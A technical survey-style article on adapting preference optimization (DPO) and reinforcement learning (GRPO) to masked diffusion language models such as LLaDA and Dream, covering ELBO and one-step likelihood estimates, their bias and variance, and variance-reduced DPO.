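# Preference optimization and reinforcement learning for diffusion language models

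## Masked diffusion models, preference data and the objectives built for autoregressive models

Chat models usually learn in stages. A language model first trains on trillions of tokens of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It then trains on instructions paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In the last stage, people mark which of two answers is better, or a program checks whether a math answer is correct, and training makes the better answers more probable. Two widely used objectives for this stage are direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Both use the probability that a model gives to a particular answer, and researchers designed both for autoregressive models, which produce text from left to right, one token at a time. Diffusion language models instead start from a blank answer and fill it in over several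 rounds, in any of a great many orders, so computing that probability exactly takes a great deal of computation.

Speed is the main attraction of these models, since one pass through the network can settle many tokens. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) reports roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single GPU for a diffusion model fine-tuned from Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters. The diffusion model's second training stage includes reinforcement learning. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduces Mercury 3, a commercial diffusion model that runs at 1,068 tokens per second and outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the open LLaDA family to 100 billion parameters, but much of the published work on training objectives uses two smaller open models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B.

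### Training on masked text

An autoregressive model with weights $\theta$ gives an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, written in response to a prompt $x$, the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(y^k \mid x, y^{<k}),$$

where $y^{<k}$ stands for the tokens before the $k$-th. Each factor is a next-token probability. Every position in the network attends only to earlier positions, so a single pass over a finished answer yields all $L$ factors at once. Their logarithms add up to the exact log-likelihood of the answer.

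A masked diffusion model learns from a different exercise. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, set it out for LLaDA. For each training text they draw a number $t$ at random between 0 and 1, then replace each token with a special mask token with probability $t$, independently of the others. At $t = 0.3$ a passage of 1,000 tokens loses about 300 of them. The network sees the damaged text $y_t$ and predicts all the missing tokens together. The loss counts only the masked positions:

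$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,y,\,y_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[y_t^i = \mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(y^i \mid y_t)\right].$$

Here $\mathrm{M}$ is the mask token, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 at masked positions and 0 elsewhere. The factor $1/t$ puts lightly and heavily masked copies on the same scale. For example, a sum of 300 terms divided by 0.3 has the same weight as a sum of 1,000 terms.

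Older masked language models such as BERT also fill in blanks, but they mask a fixed share of the text. When the share varies over the whole range from none to all, the loss becomes an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, so a model trained this way is a proper generative model. The negative of this loss is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which many of the methods in later sections use.

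Supervised fine-tuning is almost the same as pretraining, except that the prompt stays visible and only response tokens are masked. Nie and colleagues pad the short responses in each batch with end-of-sequence tokens, which the model must also predict. This teaches it to control the length of its answers, but the padding has a side effect during generation.

### Writing by unmasking

To generate text, LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a fixed number of mask tokens, say 512. At each step, the network predicts a token for every masked position, and the sampler permanently keeps some of these predictions and remasks the rest. When the noise level drops from $t$ to $s$, the sampler remasks a fraction $s/t$ of the new predictions on average. No masks remain after the last step. With 256 steps for 512 positions, each step fixes two tokens on average.

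The sampler must also choose which predictions to keep. In principle it should choose at random, because random remasking matches the masking process used in training. In practice it often keeps the predictions with the highest probability and remasks the rest, a method called low-confidence remasking. It can also divide the answer into blocks and complete them one at a time from left to right, filling in the tokens within each block in any order.

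The choice of remasking rule can greatly affect accuracy. Nie and colleagues compared the rules on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Moving from random to low-confidence remasking raised the pretrained model's accuracy from 52.3% to 64.7%, but the same change lowered the instruction-tuned model's accuracy from 72.0% to 12.9%. Accuracy fell because the instruction-tuned model had seen so many end-of-sequence tokens as padding during fine-tuning that it put far too many of them in its answers. Generating answers in blocks of 32 tokens fixed this and raised accuracy to 73.8%.

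The same weights can score 13% or 74% depending on the order in which the sampler reveals tokens. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats each step as two decisions, first choosing a token for every masked position and then choosing which positions to mask again. An autoregressive model makes only the first decision. The second also weakens the link between the training loss and the generated text, because the loss bounds the likelihood under random remasking, while a sampler that ranks predictions by confidence draws from a somewhat different distribution.

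### LLaDA and Dream

LLaDA 8B was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on 4.5 million instruction pairs. It is a transformer with the same number of layers, the same width and the same 6.98 billion non-embedding parameters as Meta's autoregressive LLaMA 3 8B, but each position attends to the whole text instead of only to earlier positions. The fine-tuned model scored 78.6% on the math benchmark GSM8K, against 78.3% for LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, but only 34.2% on the code benchmark MBPP, against 57.6%.

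*Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) took a shorter route, starting from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model from Alibaba, and continuing with masked training on 580 billion tokens. An autoregressive network uses its internal state at position $i$ to predict the token at $i+1$. Dream keeps that offset so that the new training does not have to undo what the old weights encode. It also replaces the factor $1/t$, which is the same for all masked tokens, with a weight for each masked token that depends on how much visible text is nearby. For instruction tuning, Ye and colleagues assembled 1.8 million pairs from the data of two open autoregressive projects, Tulu 3 and SmolLM 2. The pretrained Dream solved 81.0% of small Sudoku puzzles, compared with 21.0% for Qwen2.5 7B, but scored slightly lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (69.5% against 71.9%).

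Both models therefore differ from an autoregressive transformer in their attention pattern, training objective and order of generation. The transformer itself and much of the data stayed the same.

Neither model's first release included preference optimization or reinforcement learning, and some evidence suggests that this hurt their performance. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a successor to LLaDA on 12 trillion tokens. Before instruction tuning, it averages 63.9 over eight benchmarks, just ahead of Qwen2.5 7B at 63.3. After instruction tuning, it averages 67.1 on a slightly different set, while Qwen2.5 averages 77.1 and leads by almost 19 points on the MATH benchmark. They attribute most of this gap to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 received and their own model did not. That explanation is plausible but untested, since the two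 models also differ in their instruction data.

### Preference pairs and DPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). The older way to use such pairs has two stages. A separate reward model $r(x,y)$ first learns to score responses so that the scores explain the choices, usually under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer $y_w$ is

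$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high reward without straying far from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

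The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the reward model is dispensable. The maximization has a known solution, in which the best model reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

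$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But one can solve the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

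$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the preference score. It contains four sequence log-likelihoods, $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for each of the two responses under each of the two models. The gradient also depends on them. It raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, and gives more weight to pairs the model currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that dropping this weight could make the model degenerate.

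Suppose, as an invented example, that the chosen response has a log-likelihood of −118 under the trained model and −120 under the reference model, and the rejected one has −101 and −100. The trained model's log-likelihood is 2 higher than the reference model's for the chosen response and 1 lower for the rejected one, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the preference score is 0.3. Because the score depends on small differences between large numbers, an error of 3 in any one of the four log-likelihoods would reduce it to zero or double it. An autoregressive model makes no such error because its log-likelihoods are exact, but a model that can only estimate them is exposed to it.

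Nothing in the derivation mentions left-to-right order, however. It holds for any model that defines a probability for a complete answer.

### GRPO

GRPO is more closely tied to the autoregressive setting. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper relative of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. For each prompt the current model, frozen for the moment as $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, writes a group of $G$ answers. A reward model or an automatic check then gives each answer $y_i$ a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an answer is its standing within the group:

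$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Some later versions don't divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than its predecessors, because it calculates advantages only by comparing answers to the same prompt.

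Each token then contributes a term

$$J_{i,k} = \min\big(\rho_{i,k}A_i,\;\bar\rho_{i,k}A_i\big) - \beta\,D_{i,k},$$

and training maximizes the average of these terms, taken first over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group and over the prompts. Clipping turns $\rho_{i,k}$ into $\bar\rho_{i,k}$: it moves any value outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ to the nearer end of that range. The ratio itself is

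$$\rho_{i,k} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^k\mid x, y_i^{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i^k\mid x, y_i^{<k})}.$$

The importance ratio $\rho_{i,k}$ compares how probable the $k$-th token is now with how probable it was when the model wrote it. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. With a positive advantage, the objective grows as the token becomes more probable, but only until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$. Beyond that point clipping removes any further gain, which keeps a single batch from pulling the model too far. For a negative advantage the limit lies at $1-\varepsilon$. The last term is the KL penalty, which *DeepSeekMath* estimates token by token as

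$$D_{i,k} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^k\mid x,y_i^{<k})}{\pi_\theta(y_i^k\mid x,y_i^{<k})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^k\mid x,y_i^{<k})}{\pi_\theta(y_i^k\mid x,y_i^{<k})} - 1.$$

The objective therefore uses next-token probabilities from the trained model, the model that generated the samples and the reference model. The trained model's probabilities are needed even when, as in the original runs, the model takes a single update after each round of sampling. At that update $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ are identical and every ratio equals 1, but the gradient of the ratio is the gradient of the next-token log-probability, $\log\pi_\theta(y_i^k\mid x,y_i^{<k})$.

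GRPO worked well for autoregressive models. Training on about 144,000 maths questions, with 64 sampled answers per question, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

### Data, outer form and likelihood estimate

*LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that in an autoregressive model, one distribution exactly describes both how the model samples and the probability it assigns to a given text. Masked diffusion separates the two. The simplest case is a sampler that reveals one token at a time in random order. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, but even for a ten-token answer, the probability is an average over 10! (3,628,800) orders, each of which needs its own passes through the network.

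The next-token probability in GRPO poses a greater problem. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, call it either ill-defined for diffusion models or computationally demanding. One could reveal the first $k-1$ tokens of an answer, mask the rest and read off the prediction at position $k$. But that takes a separate pass for every token, and the resulting probabilities assume left-to-right generation, when the model may well have generated the last token before the second.

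DPO and GRPO each have three parts that can be treated separately here: the data, the outer form of the objective, and the likelihood. DPO's data are preference pairs, while GRPO uses prompts and a way to reward the answers. The outer form is the logistic function of a difference of log-ratios in DPO, and the clipped ratio multiplied by a group advantage in GRPO. Both forms depend on the likelihood, which an autoregressive model supplies exactly and a diffusion model has to estimate.

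The data seem easiest to reuse, since a preference pair is plain text and a unit test runs the same way whichever model wrote the code. But preference pairs written by an autoregressive model are off-policy for LLaDA. In the DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, both responses are sampled from the reference model before anyone labels them. When that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a substitute on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. The DPO objective needs only a probability for the whole answer, while GRPO as published needs one for each token given the tokens to its left, so GRPO may have to change form where DPO does not. Do the data or the form of the objective carry over to a model that generates differently, or does neither carry over until someone builds a new way to estimate the likelihood?

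## What replaces the missing sequence likelihood

With a masked diffusion model, DPO and GRPO have to use an estimate of an answer's probability. The two main candidates are the evidence lower bound (ELBO) and a one-step estimate that takes less compute.

### Why the exact likelihood is intractable

Take a sampler that reveals one token at a time in random order. Write an order as $o=(o_1,\dots,o_L)$, so that the model fills in position $o_1$ first and position $o_L$ last. Along any one order, the probability of the answer is a product of $L$ factors, just as in an autoregressive model. But the sampler could have followed any of the $L!$ orders, so the probability of the answer is the average over all of them:

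$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{L!}\sum_{o}\prod_{k=1}^{L}p_\theta\big(y^{o_k}\mid y^{o_{<k}},x\big).$$

Here $y^{o_{<k}}$ is the set of tokens revealed before step $k$, with every other position still masked. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes the partly masked texts as latent variables, meaning intermediate states that do not appear in the finished answer. Computing the likelihood requires summing the probabilities of all paths through those states.

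Each factor in the product needs its own pass through the network because each depends on a different set of visible tokens. Samplers that reveal several tokens per step add more paths, so *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) puts the total above $L!$. For the ten-token answer of the previous section, allowing a step to reveal any number of tokens raises the count from about 3.6 million orders to 102,247,563 paths.

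Averaging the products over a few hundred sampled orders would estimate the answer's probability, but both DPO and the gradient in GRPO need the logarithm of that probability. Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *TUBE* that the logarithm of a sampled average is a biased estimate, too low on average. Each sampled order also takes up to $L$ passes, and the probability of a long answer is so small that a few orders with unusually large products can dominate the average.

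### The ELBO and two ways to estimate it

The standard way around this is to take the logarithm before averaging. By Jensen's inequality, the average of some logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathcal{B}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{L!}\sum_{o}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log p_\theta\big(y^{o_k}\mid y^{o_{<k}},x\big).$$

The right-hand side is the ELBO. Because it is a sum of logarithms, sampling terms at random gives an unbiased estimate, with no need to go through them all in order.

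Consider the moment in a random order when $l$ tokens are still masked. Every set of $l$ positions is equally likely to be the masked one, and the next token to appear is equally likely to be any of the $l$. The expected contribution of that step is therefore the average log-probability of the masked tokens. There is one such step for each $l$ from 1 to $L$, which gives

$$\mathcal{B}_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{l,\,y_l}\left[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[y_l^i=\mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(y^i\mid y_l,x)\right],$$

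where $l$ is uniform on $1,\dots,L$ and $y_l$ is the answer with exactly $l$ random tokens masked. In practice, one draws $l$, masks that many tokens, runs the network once and multiplies the average log-probability of the masked tokens by $L$.

The training loss from the previous section, with its sign reversed and the prompt added, is the same quantity, with a random masking rate $t$ in place of the count $l$:

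$$\mathcal{B}_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[y_t^i=\mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(y^i\mid y_t,x)\right].$$

*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) proves that if the network does not take $t$ as an input, the diffusion loss equals the negative autoregressive log-likelihood averaged over token orders.

The two forms have the same average but different amounts of noise. At $t=0.3$, masking usually hides between 270 and 330 tokens of a 1,000-token answer, but the $1/t$ weight stays at $1/0.3$. A draw that masks 330 tokens therefore gives an estimate about 10% too large in magnitude from the count alone. The form with $L/l$ avoids this error because it divides by the number of tokens actually masked.

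Small values of $t$ are a bigger problem, because the variance of the $1/t$ form is infinite unless the implementation keeps $t$ away from zero. At $t=0.0001$ the sampler rarely masks anything, but when it does, the estimate multiplies that token's log-probability by 10,000. The weight $L/l$ never exceeds 1,000 for a 1,000-token answer. Nie et al. found the $L/l$ form more stable when they evaluated LLaDA, and Zhu et al. and Ou et al. use it for training.

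### The one-step estimate

The cheapest substitute masks the whole answer, runs the network once and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(y^k\mid x).$$

This one-step estimate is a mean-field approximation. It has no sampling noise because it uses no random masking, and it gives each token its own value, which suits the token-by-token ratios in GRPO. It equals the ELBO estimator's output when $l=L$. The ELBO averages over every level of masking, whereas the one-step estimate uses only the level that gives the model the least information.

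Ou and colleagues object that the one-step estimate ignores context from the rest of the answer. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, "ten euros" and "five dollars". With both positions masked, the model gives "ten" and "five" a probability of 0.5 each, and likewise "euros" and "dollars". The one-step estimate then gives "ten euros" a probability of 0.25, although a model revealing one token at a time would write it half the time. It also gives 0.25 to "ten dollars", which that model would never write. The one-step estimate can therefore be too low or too high and, unlike the ELBO, does not bound the likelihood.

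### A two-token example

Suppose an answer has two tokens, AB. With both positions masked, the model gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.4. The probability of A rises to 0.8 once B is visible, and the probability of B rises to 0.7 once A is visible.

| Quantity | Calculation | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | log(0.5 × 0.7) | −1.050 |
| B first, then A | log(0.4 × 0.8) | −1.139 |
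| ELBO | mean of −1.050 and −1.139 | −1.095 |
| Exact likelihood, random order | log of the mean of 0.35 and 0.32 | −1.094 |
| One-step estimate | log(0.5 × 0.4) | −1.609 |

The ELBO is only 0.001 below the exact value because the two orders give AB nearly the same probability. If the two probabilities were equal, the gap would be zero. When they differ slightly, the gap is roughly half the variance of the log-probability across orders. Ivanov and colleagues note that the orders give equal probabilities in an ideally trained model, so the gap in a real model reflects imperfect training.

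Training, however, uses random masks instead of averaging over all the orders. A single mask covers both tokens half the time, which gives an estimate of −1.609. It covers only A a quarter of the time, which gives 2 × log 0.8, or −0.446, and only B a quarter of the time, which gives 2 × log 0.7, or −0.713. The estimator is unbiased because these values average to −1.095 when weighted by their probabilities, but every single-mask estimate is off by more than 0.38. The standard deviation is 0.52, about 500 times the gap between the ELBO and the exact likelihood. Reducing it to the size of that gap would require averaging over around 270,000 masks.

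Both objectives also apply a nonlinear function to the unbiased ELBO estimate, which makes the result biased. An importance ratio, for example, needs exponentials. The three possible draws correspond to probabilities of 0.64, 0.49 and 0.20, which average to 0.38, whereas the exponential of the ELBO is 0.33. The logistic function in DPO similarly biases the loss.

The likelihood of an answer depends on the sampler as well as on the weights, which creates another discrepancy that no number of masks would remove. Suppose A and B are the model's top choices for their positions. A sampler that starts with its most confident prediction will always fill in A first, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. Under this sampler, the log-probability of AB is −1.050, which is 0.044 above the random-order value. A sampler that fills in both positions at once writes AB with a probability of 0.2, so the one-step estimate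 is exact for that sampler.

### Sampling noise in a large model

Training with an ELBO therefore introduces three errors: noise from random masking, the gap between the bound and the likelihood, and the mismatch between random orders and the order used in decoding. The noise is very large in LLaDA. Zhu and colleagues measured it on 128 preference pairs, using four masks per ELBO estimate and separate masks for the trained and the reference model. The preference score had a variance of 2,183.7, or a standard deviation of about 47. Because the score multiplies the log-likelihoods by $\beta=0.2$, the combined error in the four log-likelihood estimates was typically more than 200, or over 100 each if all four are equally noisy. In the invented DPO example of the previous section, an error of 3 was enough to cancel the score.

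They also show that the noise comes from how much of the answer the sampler masks and from which tokens it picks. In the two-token example, the amount masked accounts for 97% of the variance, because tokens are much easier to predict when the rest of the answer is visible. Drawing more masks reduces both kinds of noise but requires more passes. Zhu and colleagues designed their variance-reduced form of DPO to reduce the noise further with the same number of passes.

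### How tight the bound is

The size of the gap is less certain, and papers describe it differently. In their 2025 preprint, Zhu and colleagues called the ELBO's bias negligible for a well-trained model and said that prior work had demonstrated this. In the version published at ACL 2026, they say only that prior works suggest the gap "can be small", though they still call the bias negligible in a later passage. The more cautious wording seems right, because the three papers they cite date from 2015 and 2020 and deal mainly with image diffusion models. Ou and colleagues also call the ELBO empirically tight, citing perplexity results and DPO training. But successful DPO training can show that the ELBO is a useful proxy without showing that it is close to the true log-likelihood.

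Ivanov and colleagues measured the gap directly, on small models that write blocks of tokens from left to right and use a random order only within each block. With blocks of four tokens there are just 24 orders per block, so they could compute the exact likelihood. For longer blocks they trapped it between two bounds. The upper one comes from the fact that a tangent to the logarithm always lies above the curve:

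$$\log a\;\le\;\log b+\frac{a-b}{b}.$$

Here $a$ is the true probability and $b$ is any positive guess at it. The right-hand side is linear in $a$, so replacing $a$ with an average over sampled orders introduces no bias. The average over a separate sample of orders serves as $b$. The closer $b$ is to $a$, the tighter the bound.

The table gives their results on web text as perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better, and a lower bound on the likelihood gives an upper bound on perplexity. One column shows results from Turok and colleagues, who scored the same published models with a confidence-based order. An autoregressive model trained on the same data has a perplexity of 17.54.

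| Tokens per block | ELBO, random order | True value, random order | Exact value, confidence order (Turok and colleagues) | Whole block in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | at most 21.36 | 18.46 | 19.73 | 97.78 |
| 8 | at most 22.18 | 18.67 to 19.24 | 20.37 | 221.54 |
| 16 | at most 22.81 | 18.47 to 19.30 | 20.76 | 398.63 |

The ELBO understates the log-likelihood by about 0.15 per token for blocks of four tokens, and by between 0.17 and 0.21 for blocks of 16. This fits a derivation in *Block Diffusion* (2025), which shows that the bound is exact for blocks of one token, where the model is autoregressive, and loosens as the blocks grow. An error of 0.15 per token adds up to about 30 over a 200-token answer. LLaDA's training treats the entire answer as one block, which should widen the gap, but LLaDA is also far larger than these models, which may narrow it. Ivanov and colleagues warn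 that their method would be hard to apply to long answers without blocks, because the probabilities become too small to estimate reliably.

The last column gives the one-step estimate for blocks of four, eight or 16 tokens, where the model predicts the whole block at once without seeing any of its other tokens. Even for blocks this short, the estimate is far worse than the ELBO, and it gets worse quickly as the block grows.

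A gap of 30 would badly distort the DPO loss if it affected only one of the four log-likelihoods. But the preference score subtracts the reference model's ELBO from the trained model's ELBO for the same answer, and because the two models start out identical, their gaps initially cancel exactly. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that the symmetry of the DPO loss and the smoothness of the logistic function reduce the effect of the approximation error. Their argument is reasonable but qualitative, and the cancellation could weaken as training moves the two models apart.

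It is also weakest for rejected answers. Raising a lower bound to a given level guarantees that the likelihood is at least that high, but lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that the likelihood falls. In the two-token example, suppose AB is the rejected answer and training changes the probabilities of the two orders from 0.35 and 0.32 to 0.60 and 0.07. The ELBO would fall from −1.095 to −1.585, which would reduce the DPO loss, yet the model would write AB exactly as often as before.

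### The order used in decoding

The ELBO assumes a random unmasking order, while LLaDA and Dream usually choose which positions to unmask by some measure of confidence. The ELBO depends only on the model's weights, so its value is the same whether the remasking rule ruins LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K or restores it.

Turok and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the likelihood under the real sampler. If the rule for choosing positions is deterministic, only one order can produce a given answer, so the sum over orders has a single term. To compute that term, they replay the generation. They start from a fully masked answer, use the rule to choose the next positions, record the log-probabilities of the correct tokens there, reveal those tokens and repeat. The result is exact for that sampler. The method does not cover samplers that choose positions at random or change tokens already revealed.

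When LLaDA 8B reveals one token at a time in blocks of 32, this exact perplexity is 14.50 on Wikitext, compared with 15.29 from the ELBO. The corresponding figures are 36.00 and 39.04 on Lambada, and 78.91 and 85.17 on AG News. These differences of 5 to 8% amount to 11 to 16 nats in the log-likelihood of a 200-token text. They reflect both the looseness of the bound and the change of order, which may act in opposite directions. In the small block models, the confidence order gives a higher perplexity than the true random-order value, so comparing it with the ELBO understates how loose the bound is. If LLaDA behaves similarly, its bound is looser than the 5 to 8% suggests.

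All of these measurements use human-written text. On answers a model generated itself, the comparison should favour the order it used to generate them, because no distribution gives a sampler's output a higher average log-likelihood than the sampler's own distribution does. This matters more for GRPO, which trains on the model's fresh samples, than for DPO on stored responses.

Some evidence suggests that these errors affect comparisons between answers, which preference training depends on. Turok and colleagues had LLaDA 8B take six multiple-choice tests by picking the answer with the highest likelihood. With the ELBO, estimated from 128 masks, average accuracy was 54.3%. With the exact likelihood, it was 56.8% under a confidence-based order and 58.5% under a left-to-right order. On one reading-comprehension test from the LSAT, the left-to-right order raised accuracy from 55.4% to 65.1%.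 The weights were the same throughout, so the ELBO had ranked some wrong answers above the right ones.

The exact method needs one pass per decoding step, which can mean hundreds of passes for a long answer, and training must also send gradients back through them. Ou and colleagues put the usual number of decoding steps at between 50 and 1,000, compared with two to four masks for an ELBO estimate. Some reinforcement-learning methods follow the real decoding order despite the extra computation, but for DPO on hundreds of thousands of stored pairs, the ELBO requires much less computation.

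## DPO with variance-reduced likelihood estimates

Variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO) replaces the exact log-likelihoods in DPO with ELBO estimates. Most of the method is designed to reduce the noise these estimates introduce. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B Instruct with VRPO on 350,000 preference pairs to produce LLaDA 1.5.

### Four ELBOs in the loss

Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the preference score becomes

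$$s_\theta=\beta\big[\mathcal{B}_\theta(y_w)-\mathcal{B}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big]-\beta\big[\mathcal{B}_\theta(y_l)-\mathcal{B}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big],$$

and the loss for one pair is $\ell(s_\theta)=-\log\sigma(s_\theta)$.

For each pair, a training step makes $n$ randomly masked copies of each response for each model. The trained model and the reference model predict the masked tokens, and averaging over the copies gives four ELBO estimates, which are combined into an estimated score $\hat s$. The gradient flows only through the trained model because the reference model is frozen.

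### How noise in the score biases the loss

The score is computed by adding and subtracting four ELBOs, so unbiased estimates of the ELBOs give an unbiased estimate of the score. But the loss is a nonlinear function of the score, so the loss estimate can still be biased. For example, if the true score is 0 and the estimate is +4 or −4 with equal probability, the score estimate is correct on average. The loss is 0.02 in one case and 4.02 in the other, so it averages 2.02, compared with 0.69 at the true score.

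Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, noise in $\hat s$ always makes the average loss too high. For small errors around a score of zero, the excess is about one eighth of the variance of $\hat s$. This excess depends on the trained model's weights, so it slightly changes the training objective. The model can lower its average loss by making its score less sensitive to the choice of mask, as well as by ranking pairs correctly.

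Zhu and colleagues bound the damage in terms of the score's variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big|\ell(\hat s)-\ell(s_\theta)\big|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}\big(\ell(\hat s)\big)\le 4\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s).$$

Both bounds follow from the slope of $\log\sigma$, which lies between 0 and 1, so an error in the score can't produce a larger error in the loss. The score's average absolute error is in turn at most its standard deviation. The left-hand inequality limits the average absolute error in the loss, which is at least as large as the bias, though Zhu and colleagues present it as a bound on the bias itself. Both bounds are loose. The variance bound doesn't need its factor of 4, because a variance is never larger than the mean squared distance from any fixed value, here $\ell(s_\theta)$. For small errors, halving the variance of the score roughly halves the bias, while the left-hand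 bound falls by only 29%.

A larger batch also reduces noise, but it does not reduce this bias. In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues split the variance of the loss over a batch of $m$ pairs into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mathcal L})=\frac{V_{\mathrm{data}}+V_{\mathrm{pref}}}{m}.$$

$V_{\mathrm{data}}$ comes from the choice of pairs in the batch, and $V_{\mathrm{pref}}$ comes from the random masks. Doubling the batch size halves both, but each pair's loss is still too high on average, so the bias of the batch loss stays the same. This is the theoretical reason for reducing the noise within each pair.

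### Whether the gaps cancel

Less noise brings the estimated score closer to the ELBO-based score, which may still differ from the score that exact likelihoods would give. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to a related family of generative models, writes the ELBO as the log-likelihood minus a gap $D$. Putting this into the DPO score gives

$$s_\theta=s_{\mathrm{exact}}-\beta\Big[\big(D_\theta(y_w)-D_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big)-\big(D_\theta(y_l)-D_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

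This error vanishes if training changes the gap by the same amount for both responses, even if the gaps are large. But if training widens the gap on a 200-token rejected response by 0.01 per token and leaves the chosen response's gap unchanged, the ELBO-based score with $\beta=0.2$ is 0.4 higher than the exact score. The loss then falls without a matching change in the model's actual preference.

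*Information-Theoretic Discrete Diffusion* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gap is zero for a denoiser that predicts masked tokens optimally. This doesn't guarantee a zero gap under DPO, because DPO moves the model away from the distribution it learned to predict and doesn't require its predictions to stay consistent across unmasking orders.

The rejected response remains the weak point. *SPG* (2025) likewise finds the ELBO better suited to raising a likelihood than to lowering one. In the earlier example of two orders with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.07, halving either probability lowers the ELBO by 0.35. But halving the larger one reduces the likelihood by 45%, while halving the smaller one reduces it by only 5%. An objective that lowers the ELBO therefore does not favor the change that reduces the likelihood more.

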